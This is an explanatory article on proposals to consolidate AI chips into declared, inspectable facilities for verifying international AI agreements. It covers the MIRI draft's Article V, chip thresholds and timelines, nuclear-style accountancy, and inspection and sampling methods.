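# Consolidating AI chips into declared, monitored facilities

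## What does consolidating AI chips mean, and why is it proposed?

Consolidating AI chips is a proposed requirement that anyone holding more than a set quantity of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence keep them in declared facilities. These are data centers that a government reports to its treaty partners or their inspection body and opens to inspection. The proposal comes from research on how rival governments could limit the most powerful AI systems without having to trust one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included such a rule in a model treaty, the MIRI draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Supporters often compare the idea to how inspectors already account for nuclear material.

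### Chips, clusters and computing capacity

An AI chip is a processor designed for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. One of the best known, Nvidia's H100, cost roughly $30,000 in 2025. Operators wire chips into clusters so that many can work on one job. They house the clusters in data centers, which supply power, cooling and network connections. A small cluster fits in a cabinet, while the largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of chips.

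Most jobs that run on these chips, known as workloads, are either training or inference. Training produces or changes a model by processing a very large amount of data and adjusting the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Inference runs a finished model, for instance when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both, so knowing that someone has them is not enough to tell how they are being used.

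Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point. They give a chip's speed in FLOP per second. An H100 has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second when it works with 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI. Real jobs fall short of the peak, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 50 percent utilization, an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. That gives a simple conversion:

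time in seconds = size of the training run in FLOP ÷ (number of H100s × 10¹⁵)

For example, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By the formula, a single H100 would take about 127 years to do that, 16 would take nearly eight years, and 1,000 would take about 46 days. The conversion is only a rule of thumb, because an H100 runs at about half the speed with 16-bit numbers, and badly tuned software can waste far more than half of the chip's peak speed.

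Chips differ in speed, so proposals measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Nvidia's later B200 counts as a little over two H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows 16 H100s or about seven B200s.

### The verification problem

Suppose two rival countries, each with 100,000 H100-equivalents, agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Even if one country keeps its word, it will worry about the other, because it has no way to tell what the other's chips are doing. Satellites show the buildings, cooling plant and power lines, but permitted and forbidden jobs both use these. Either country's whole stock could in principle reach the ceiling in 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, so the other's intelligence services cannot count on a forbidden training run lasting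 long enough to be noticed.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the American research institute RAND, explains why a lack of verification can prevent an agreement that both sides want. A state that limits itself while its rival does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage, so it may refuse limits that it would accept if it could check on the other side. Baker, Kulp and colleagues find some hope in the history of arms control. They think the Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that a grave shared danger can lead even enemies to cooperate deeply and fairly fast, though perhaps only where each can verify what the other does.

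They divide the checking into two jobs. First, inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the operator reports and that they follow the rules. Second, inspectors must confirm that there are no undeclared uses, which requires accounting for all the running time of known data centers and ruling out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips.

Finding the chips has to come before checking how they are used. Suppose country B has 100,000 H100-equivalents but declares only 90,000 and keeps the rest in a converted warehouse. Even if inspectors checked every calculation on the declared chips perfectly, the agreement would still fail, because the 10,000 undeclared chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. To discover that chips were missing, inspectors would need a reliable total and a location for each part of it.

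Scher and colleagues would first locate existing chips and track new ones as factories make them, then monitor how the chips are used. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. To find chips already sold, they would combine mandatory reporting with sales records, power consumption data, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They chose to control chips because frontier AI development needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialized, while code and data can cross a border in seconds. But they acknowledge that a given amount of computing also yields a more capable model each year as methods improve. Even a perfect count of chips would not measure that improvement.

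Knowing where a chip is does not establish who is using it, either. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, recounts a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a California server maker that belongs to the Chinese company Inspur. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's most advanced chips. The machines served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 but not its American subsidiary. A location check would presumably have found the servers in Southeast Asia, as listed in the shipping papers, but would not have shown that Chinese companies were using them.

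So somebody has to check what the chips compute, and at present that probably means going to them. Baker and colleagues expect that security features inside chips, and monitoring devices attached to them, could eventually do much of this checking, but they also expect cheats to get around both until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews with staff need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Consolidation would make that access feasible, because inspectors can be present in a limited number of known buildings but not in every office, laboratory and garage that might hold a few dozen chips.

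### Four arrangements under one name

People use "consolidation" to mean at least four arrangements, which would require very different things of a chip owner. An owner might be a university with 40 H100s in a basement, worth about $1.25 million at the 2025 price.

Under a reporting rule, the university can keep its chips in the basement. It only has to tell an authority where they are and report again when it moves or sells them.

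A site rule restricts chips to certain kinds of building. The university might get its basement accepted if it lets inspectors in and meets the rule's security standard. Otherwise it has to move the chips out. A site rule need not reduce the number of sites, because a thousand owners could each get a room accepted, and inspectors would then have a thousand rooms to visit.

Physical merging moves small clusters into larger sites, which reduces the number of sites. A university, for example, could still own its chips and log in from campus, much as cloud customers do now, while a company ran the building and controlled physical access.

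If the chips were pooled under international control, a group of states, or a body they set up, would hold them and decide which workloads run on them, instead of the university. The MIRI draft has a different aim. Scher and colleagues mention a joint global AI project among the alternatives to a halt, but reject these alternatives because, they argue, nobody, including international bodies, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

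"Consolidation" on its own means the site rule, which requires holdings of AI chips above a set quantity to be kept in declared facilities, whoever owns them. Some merging would probably follow, because many small owners would find it cheaper to rent space in a declared facility than to convert their own site into one. Pooling would not follow, because states would have to agree on it separately, and it raises questions about control that the site rule does not.

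### Easier to inspect, easier to seize

Consolidation is proposed mainly because it would leave inspectors with far fewer sites to monitor. A million H100-equivalents kept in groups of 16 would be spread across 62,500 sites. If each site held 100,000, there would be only ten, and an inspection body could keep staff at all of them permanently. Requiring consolidation would also make violations easier to prove. An inspector who found 500 chips in an undeclared warehouse would no longer have to show that somebody had used them for a forbidden job, perhaps months earlier, because keeping them there would itself be a violation. Baker and colleagues add that an agreement can also define refusing to cooperate with inspectors as a breach, so that a state gains little by denying them access.

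However, the same ten halls are easier to seize or dominate. A government that sends soldiers to one of them acquires 100,000 chips in a morning, already installed, powered and wired together. By the conversion above, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by the end of that afternoon. Taking as many from 6,250 scattered owners would be slow and very public. Even without soldiers, whoever decides which workloads may run in the ten halls has a say over most of the computing that AI depends on, and could use it against competitors or political opponents.

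Researchers who favor verification concede part of this. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralize information and power, and they suggest safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement opens some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think it opens fewer than the present course does. Readers will find that comparison more persuasive the worse they expect an unrestrained race to end. The two claims can both be true, since the benefit and the danger both come from having a small number of sites. It is still unclear how the two compare in size, and whether legal or technical safeguards can reduce the danger without giving up the benefit.

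### The political position in December 2026

No state is known to have adopted consolidation. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. The current talks between the United States and China cover much less.

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and open a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither side committed to slowing AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*,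 2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that stays under human control, but it does not mention chip limits or inspections. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails, but BigGo is a news aggregator and the Chinese account does not mention any. Disputes over chips and export controls outlasted the summit, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,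 and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente.

China has shown more interest in general rules, at least in public. In October its foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier his ministry had said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Neither statement mentions where chips should be or who might inspect them.

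The current bill closest to consolidation is the Chip Security Act, an American bill against smuggling. It would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad, through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called these mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said people from Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could implement them.

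The bill belongs with the reporting rules. It applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, and is meant to establish whether they have reached a forbidden destination, regardless of what they are computing. Inspections are optional, since the Commerce Department would choose which methods to use. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits would give a holder time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. In early December, Congress was still negotiating whether to attach the bill to the annual defense act. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed for the first time a slate of bills that would tighten restrictions on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

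## What would the published proposals require?

Article V of the MIRI draft is probably the most complete consolidation rule published so far. It puts duties on governments, which would then have to pass laws binding the companies, universities and agencies that own chips. An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would set policy for the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate inspections and receive the records.

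### Article V, paragraph by paragraph

Article V applies to any covered chip cluster, meaning a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second connect their machines, or if they work together on a job over any network. Three standard Nvidia servers in one building, with eight H100s each, are a covered cluster, as is every supercomputer.

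A cluster also counts if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. An earlier version of the definition had no memory limit. MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that this left a loophole, because a violator could train one model across many small clusters that each fell outside the definition. Each site usually has to hold all or much of the model in memory, so a memory limit also restricts the model's size.

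Once the agreement took effect, each government would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, list the chips and move them to declared facilities. It could not break up a cluster to escape the rule. For instance, a university with 40 H100s could not keep them out of the register by sending 16 to the physics department, 16 to biology and eight to a hospital.

The facilities would have to be open to physical inspection. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments would also try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. This follows START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which kept intercontinental missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. But Scher and colleagues do not insist on separation, because data centers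 often mix the two kinds of hardware and monitoring them together could be easier than separating them.

A government also may not spread its chips over more sites than inspectors can cover, and the Technical Body can require it to merge sites. Even if a thousand small sites were accepted at first, the government would probably have to merge them later.

By the same 120-day deadline, each government would submit a register of its covered clusters. The register would list where the chips are, their type and number, how they are connected, and any serial numbers or other unique identifiers. The government would have to update it at least every 90 days.

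Moving chips, even between two sites in the same country, would require 14 days' notice and the Technical Body's approval, and inspectors could watch the move. The Technical Body would normally approve sales within and between member states and refuse sales to anyone else. In an emergency, such as a flood at a data center, a government could move the chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

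The last provision of Article V counts broken chips as working ones until the Technical Body certifies that they have been destroyed under supervision. Owners could not salvage parts without permission. Without this rule, a government could declare 5,000 chips scrap, repair them, and run them somewhere inspectors had no reason to visit. The rule would inconvenience honest operators, who would have to keep accounting for failed chips. Sending a faulty chip back to its maker would presumably count as a transfer and require the usual two weeks' notice.

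Holdings below the limit could stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as nobody pools them, rotates them between sites to avoid monitoring or uses them for forbidden training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of more than one H100-equivalent to notice anyone assembling a new cluster. Scher and colleagues don't propose registering every chip outside the clusters, partly because they expect few to be unaccounted for once the clusters are on record.

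### Which chips would move?

Consolidation under Article V would leave most chips where they are. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to stay in place and remain privately owned, once they have tamper-resistant monitoring equipment and better physical security. Their chips would have to move only if a site could not be secured. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. The draft gives no general rule for clusters between those sizes. Wherever the chips are, inspectors would monitor how they are used, and larger training runs would need approval.

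Most of the disruption would fall on small owners, who have most of the clusters but few of the chips. Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters hold most of the chips. If so, authorities could register most of the world's AI chips within days, though registering most of the clusters would take much longer.

Governments could reduce the burden on owners of small clusters by buying the clusters, or by letting owners keep title to them and subsidizing the electricity at the new site. They might also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. In the United States, the government could base compulsory purchases on the Fifth Amendment, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

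Scher and colleagues do not think remote access is an onerous requirement, because cloud customers already work remotely. That seems right for a laboratory that runs ordinary jobs. The argument is less convincing for a hospital that is not allowed to send patient records off its premises, or for engineers who need to handle the chips to study them.

### Why 16 chips?

The limit of 16 follows from the draft's limits on training. A training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval, and one above 10²⁴ FLOP would be banned. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second each, 16 H100s manage 1.6 × 10¹⁶ together, so:

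10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Somebody with 16 undeclared chips could therefore easily reach the threshold for approval, but would need a very long time to reach the threshold for the ban. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think training on such a small scale probably poses minimal risk.

The 16-chip limit is less effective at enforcing the draft's third ceiling, which bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10²³ FLOP. This ban is meant to stop people from substantially modifying powerful models that anyone can already download. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 72 days, so an owner could break the ban without ever having to declare a chip. The draft's notes on the 16-chip limit do not cover this case.

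Scher and colleagues also give practical reasons for the limit of 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few individuals. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They acknowledge that enforcing even a limit of 16 will be a challenge, but say it might have to fall to eight. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the Technical Body could change the limit immediately for 30 days. Keeping the change for longer would require the Executive Council's approval.

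The opposite objection is that a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest training runs at the time of the draft used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 does roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, so 16 of them would need about 2,000 years to match such a run. Those runs had not caused a catastrophe, so it might be enough to ensure that unmonitored owners would need 50 years to match one. Even if better methods cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, that would allow a limit of about 64 H100s.

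The division is correct, although using 8-bit numbers would cut the 1,981 years to about 990. But the run in the objection is 500 times larger than the draft allows. With 64 H100s, an owner could reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The disagreement is therefore mostly about where the ban should start. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* attributes the choice of threshold to uncertainty about how much computing a dangerous model would take.

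Progress in training methods is a second reason for caution. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall tenfold in a little over two years, and in under six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start.

To keep pace with the same trend, the limit would have to drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three, at which point governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider that undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is partly why their draft also restricts AI research. There is a fair case for a limit of 64 chips if the research restrictions can be expected to hold, but if research continues despite them, even 16 would soon be too many.

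*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements or their verification. Two of them, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, also regulate clusters by speed, but with higher thresholds of 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. Operators of clusters above those thresholds would need a license, but Koopmanschap and Barten find no consolidation requirement in either plan.

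### Starting with the largest sites

Article V gives every cluster the same 120 days. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues describe a staged alternative that would give governments ten days to declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and so on down. The staging would give intelligence services time to build their capacity to find smaller sites.

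An appendix to the same draft has a different and mostly faster timetable:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

The last two columns nearly match, so except at the very largest sites, a cluster that started a forbidden run on the first day would come under monitoring at about the time the run finished, or slightly before. Under the slower timetable in the notes, a site with 10,000 chips could go unmonitored for 40 days while the ban was already in force, long enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 35 times the banned level.

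However, the appendix's timeline conflicts with Article V's 120-day deadline. A government that took two years to find its smallest clusters would miss that deadline by about 20 months. Negotiators would have to choose between the two timelines, and 120 days looks optimistic for clusters that have to move, because Scher and colleagues say some receiving facilities might need new capacity first.

Any staged plan gives states more time to hide chips and set up secret data centers. A government with 5,000 chips in a facility that inspectors will not visit for weeks can move some of them out and declare the rest. The appendix would require owners of all covered clusters, whatever their size, to report them to their own government on the first day. Inspectors and national officials would go straight to the major data centers to stop chips from leaving, and aircraft or satellites would be used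 to monitor for suspicious activity. These steps would help against a company that wanted to cheat, but less against a government hiding its own chips, because that government would be the one receiving the reports.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, as a precedent for starting with what can be checked. Of the two staged versions, the one in the appendix seems better, but before the agreement takes effect, governments would already need to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents and preparing facilities to receive the chips that move.

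### Registries, audits and incentives

Baker (2023) sketches a lighter arrangement in an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. States would keep data-center-quality AI chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites or facilities that destroy old chips, except during time-limited transit between these sites. They would report the chips' locations, technical details and unique identifiers to an international organization and keep the information up to date.

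The sketch is milder than Article V because states would not need permission to move chips and nobody could order them to merge sites. It is stricter in one respect, because it sets no minimum quantity. The university would have to get its basement accepted as a data center, and a single H100 in an office computer could be a violation. Baker notes that the rule might need additions so that individuals could own common chips without opening a loophole. The appendix is meant to show that inspectors could check chip accounts mainly with methods that have worked in nuclear arms control, and is expressly not a policy suggestion.

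*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on the export controls of the United States and its allies. Each state-of-the-art chip would get a unique identifier, and a registry would track it from the factory to its destruction, but the agreement would not restrict where chips are kept. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

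The next step would be a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be held accountable, which would give sellers a reason to be careful about their customers. Auditors would visit randomly chosen suppliers and data centers to check their chips against the registry. Later, chips might have built-in controls. Under this plan the university could keep its H100s in the basement, though auditors might inspect them.

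Belfield's proposal would enforce international safeguards on AI mainly by controlling access to new chips. Countries that did not accept the safeguards could not import state-of-the-art chips in large quantities. Because chips go out of date within a few years, a country could not simply stockpile them and then leave the agreement. Belfield acknowledges that this would encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries, and that excluded countries might resent it as an unfair division of the world, much as critics resent the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China might also see it as hostile.

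How strict the rules on location must be depends heavily on how small a violation they are meant to catch. Belfield's plan can rely on random audits because it targets much larger training runs than the MIRI draft does. It takes 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training. A violator would need nearly 12,000 H100s to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 100 days, and a random audit should reveal that many missing chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time would need only about 116, which auditors could easily miss.

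Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, come closer to consolidation but rely partly on persuasion. They propose a registry, physical inspections of a random sample of chips and, if necessary, cameras and perimeter controls to stop chips from leaving. To simplify monitoring, they suggest moving chips into a few data centers while the current owners still own them.

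The proposals would start before any treaty exists, with tax incentives or infrastructure help for universities and start-ups that place their chips in large data centers. A government could also build a computing center that these institutions could use cheaply, giving them less reason to buy chips. The university in the example could refuse the offer and keep its chips in its basement. Incentives would be much easier to pass than a mandate, but they would miss the owners who most want to avoid attention.

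### How common is consolidation among the proposals?

Koopmanschap and Barten find that only one of the eight plans, the MIRI draft, includes moving chips into monitored facilities. They find that seven plans include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors.

Koopmanschap and Barten's count of plans that include consolidation should probably be two of eight, not one. They give Scher and Thiergart's report no mark for consolidation, although Scher and Thiergart suggest tax incentives and fewer data centers, and write that verification would probably benefit from physically centralizing computing power, both within countries and between them. Koopmanschap and Barten mark a category if a plan contains at least one policy of that type, so the report should have qualified. Its proposal is only advice, though, whereas the other plan makes consolidation a binding duty.

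The correction does little to broaden support for consolidation, because both plans come from MIRI and share a first author, Aaron Scher. The low count is also weak evidence that other researchers reject the idea. Four of the eight plans cover verification methods rather than a complete agreement, so there was less reason for them to specify where chips should be. Koopmanschap and Barten base their own analysis on consolidation, partly because an operator can cut the power to all the chips in a facility from a single point if every other check fails.

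## Can chips be accounted for like nuclear material?

A register of AI chips would be of little use unless inspectors could tell when it was wrong. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It uses a method called material accountancy, which compares the stock recorded in a plant's books with what is physically there. Inspectors have since added many other kinds of evidence, but the IAEA (2014) said that accountancy would remain at the core of their work.

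### How the nuclear books work

The operator of a nuclear plant records what enters and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. The period between these inventories is usually a year, according to FDD (2017), a research institute in Washington. At the end of it, inspectors work out the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but it measures 518 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. Somebody may have stolen the 2 kg, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly off. In plants that handle powders and liquids, the MUF is almost never zero, and the possible error grows with the size of the plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within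 1 percent, nobody can use the books alone to rule out a loss of 80 kg.

Inspectors judge how serious a loss would be by comparing it with a "significant quantity". The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium it is 8 kg, so the uncertainty in the large plant equals ten significant quantities. For highly enriched uranium, it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

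Inspectors also need to notice a loss within a certain time. The agency's rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is that this time should roughly match how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components. The resulting goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

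A yearly inventory cannot meet a monthly goal, so inspectors rely on seals and cameras between inventories. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records who came near it. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again.

### A balance sheet for chips

The same bookkeeping works for a data center, with a count in place of a weight:

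expected count = opening count + arrivals − departures − certified destructions

Suppose a hall starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 8,000, sends away 3,000 and destroys 450 under supervision. It should then hold 104,550. If inspectors count 104,530, 20 chips are missing. Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium in solution, which can leave residue in pipes. They are more like intact fuel assemblies, which nuclear inspectors also count as items.

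Chips are harder to account for than nuclear material in other ways. Plutonium emits radiation that instruments can detect, and handling it leaves traces that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces. Neither method can find a chip that someone has carried out of a building. Seals would also be less useful in a data center than in a storage vault, because technicians have to open servers to repair them. Cameras at the doors and searches of outgoing equipment would probably work better.

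A significant quantity of chips is also difficult to define. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but a small number of chips can do as much computation as a large number if they run for longer. Under the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the quantity depends on how quickly inspectors would notice a loss. If they took 90 days, the interval at which governments must update the register, about 130 missing H100-equivalents would be enough to reach the limit. If they took a year, about 32 would be enough.

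Chips also become obsolete, whereas plutonium-239 takes some 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Belfield argues that obsolescence discourages stockpiling, but it helps much less if the rule sets a fixed threshold in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, rates Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, at just under a third of an H100, so about 51 A100s equal 16 H100s. Since training methods keep improving, those 51 chips may even become more useful for a forbidden project as they age, so removing them from a register just because their owners no longer want them would not be safe.

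### From the factory to the shredder

Full nuclear safeguards start when material becomes pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, so they don't cover mines. The nearest equivalent starting point for AI chips is packaging, the step that joins a processor to its high-speed memory. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch's research. Only three companies make the memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, so inspectors could check a packager's output against its memory purchases. A plant that bought enough memory for 100,000 chips but registered 95,000 would have to show inspectors the rejected chips or the unused memory.

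The sender and the receiver should both record each shipment of chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest picking chips at random and tracing each one through contracts, bills of lading, transport logs and the receiving facility's records. They rate this check as having low effectiveness on its own, because people can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies. Many chips also pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers before they reach a data center.

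China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but customs offices can classify the same goods differently, and dollar totals do not identify individual chips. A register with serial numbers would let investigators look for chips that were recorded entering China but not leaving Malaysia.

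When the chips arrive, the operator would record each serial number along with the hall, rack and server that holds the chip. Serial number labels are weak identification because someone could move one to another chip. Each advanced AI chip also contains a unique cryptographic key that a working chip can use to prove its identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for screening and the key for confirmation. Checking the key takes longer and requires the chip to be powered on.

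Some chips will fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. That is only about five chips a year, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different. At the same rate, a hall with 100,000 chips would need 450 replacements a year, more than one a day. If each chip spent two weeks away for repair, about 17 would be missing at any moment even if none had been stolen, slightly more than the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft. Inspectors would need up-to-date repair records to avoid mistaking ordinary maintenance for theft.

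The last entry is destruction. The IAEA can stop safeguarding material that a state has used up, diluted beyond use or made practically impossible to recover. The MIRI draft follows the same logic by counting a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. This rule is probably easier to apply to chips, because a shredded processor is plainly beyond repair.

### An inspection, step by step

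Avellar and Grunewald designed their procedure for US export controls, with steps that could be in place in about a year. Inspectors would come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces the controls, or from accredited private auditors. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later support international agreements.

Before the visit, the company submits its export license, a statement of what the chips are for, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the shipping logs. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare the number of chips with the records and check the serial numbers of a random sample. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, save screenshots of the inventory system, and file a report that lists any discrepancies and the company's explanations.

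Part of the procedure responds to an alleged deception. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already gone to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Counting boxes with the right stickers would not have exposed the dummies. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, look for signs of tampering on labels, and check the identity of the people they meet.

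The procedure also depends on incomplete records. BIS knows what companies have shipped over the years, but usually not what each data center holds now, so it has the equation's arrivals but no reliable opening count. One group of approved foreign data centers already has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending these requirements to others.

One proposal for places that inspectors cannot visit often is a live video tour in which the auditor tells staff which rack to open, so that a prepared or AI-generated video would not match. Another is to demand particular chips by serial number. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, and failure would trigger an investigation. The owner could not choose which chips to show, although someone might still submit a convincing replica. Under a treaty, the chips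 would presumably go to the inspection body's own office, since China is unlikely to send its chips to a US embassy.

### How many chips should inspectors check?

Inspectors rarely need to examine everything. If a fraction p of the listed chips is missing and they look for n chips chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips on a list are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one gap. The length of the list hardly matters, so 300 checks work about as well for 20 million chips as for 100,000. This is a strong argument for random inspection, but it holds only for fairly large losses. If 0.1 percent were missing, 300 checks would find a gap only 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance.

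One percent of a 100,000-chip hall is 1,000 chips, far more than the MIRI draft's limit. To find smaller losses in the same hall with 95 percent probability, inspectors would need many more checks:

| Missing H100s | Time they would need for 10²⁴ FLOP | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | about 300 |
| 130 | 89 days | about 2,300 |
| 32 | 1 year | about 8,900 |
| 16 | 2 years | about 17,000 |

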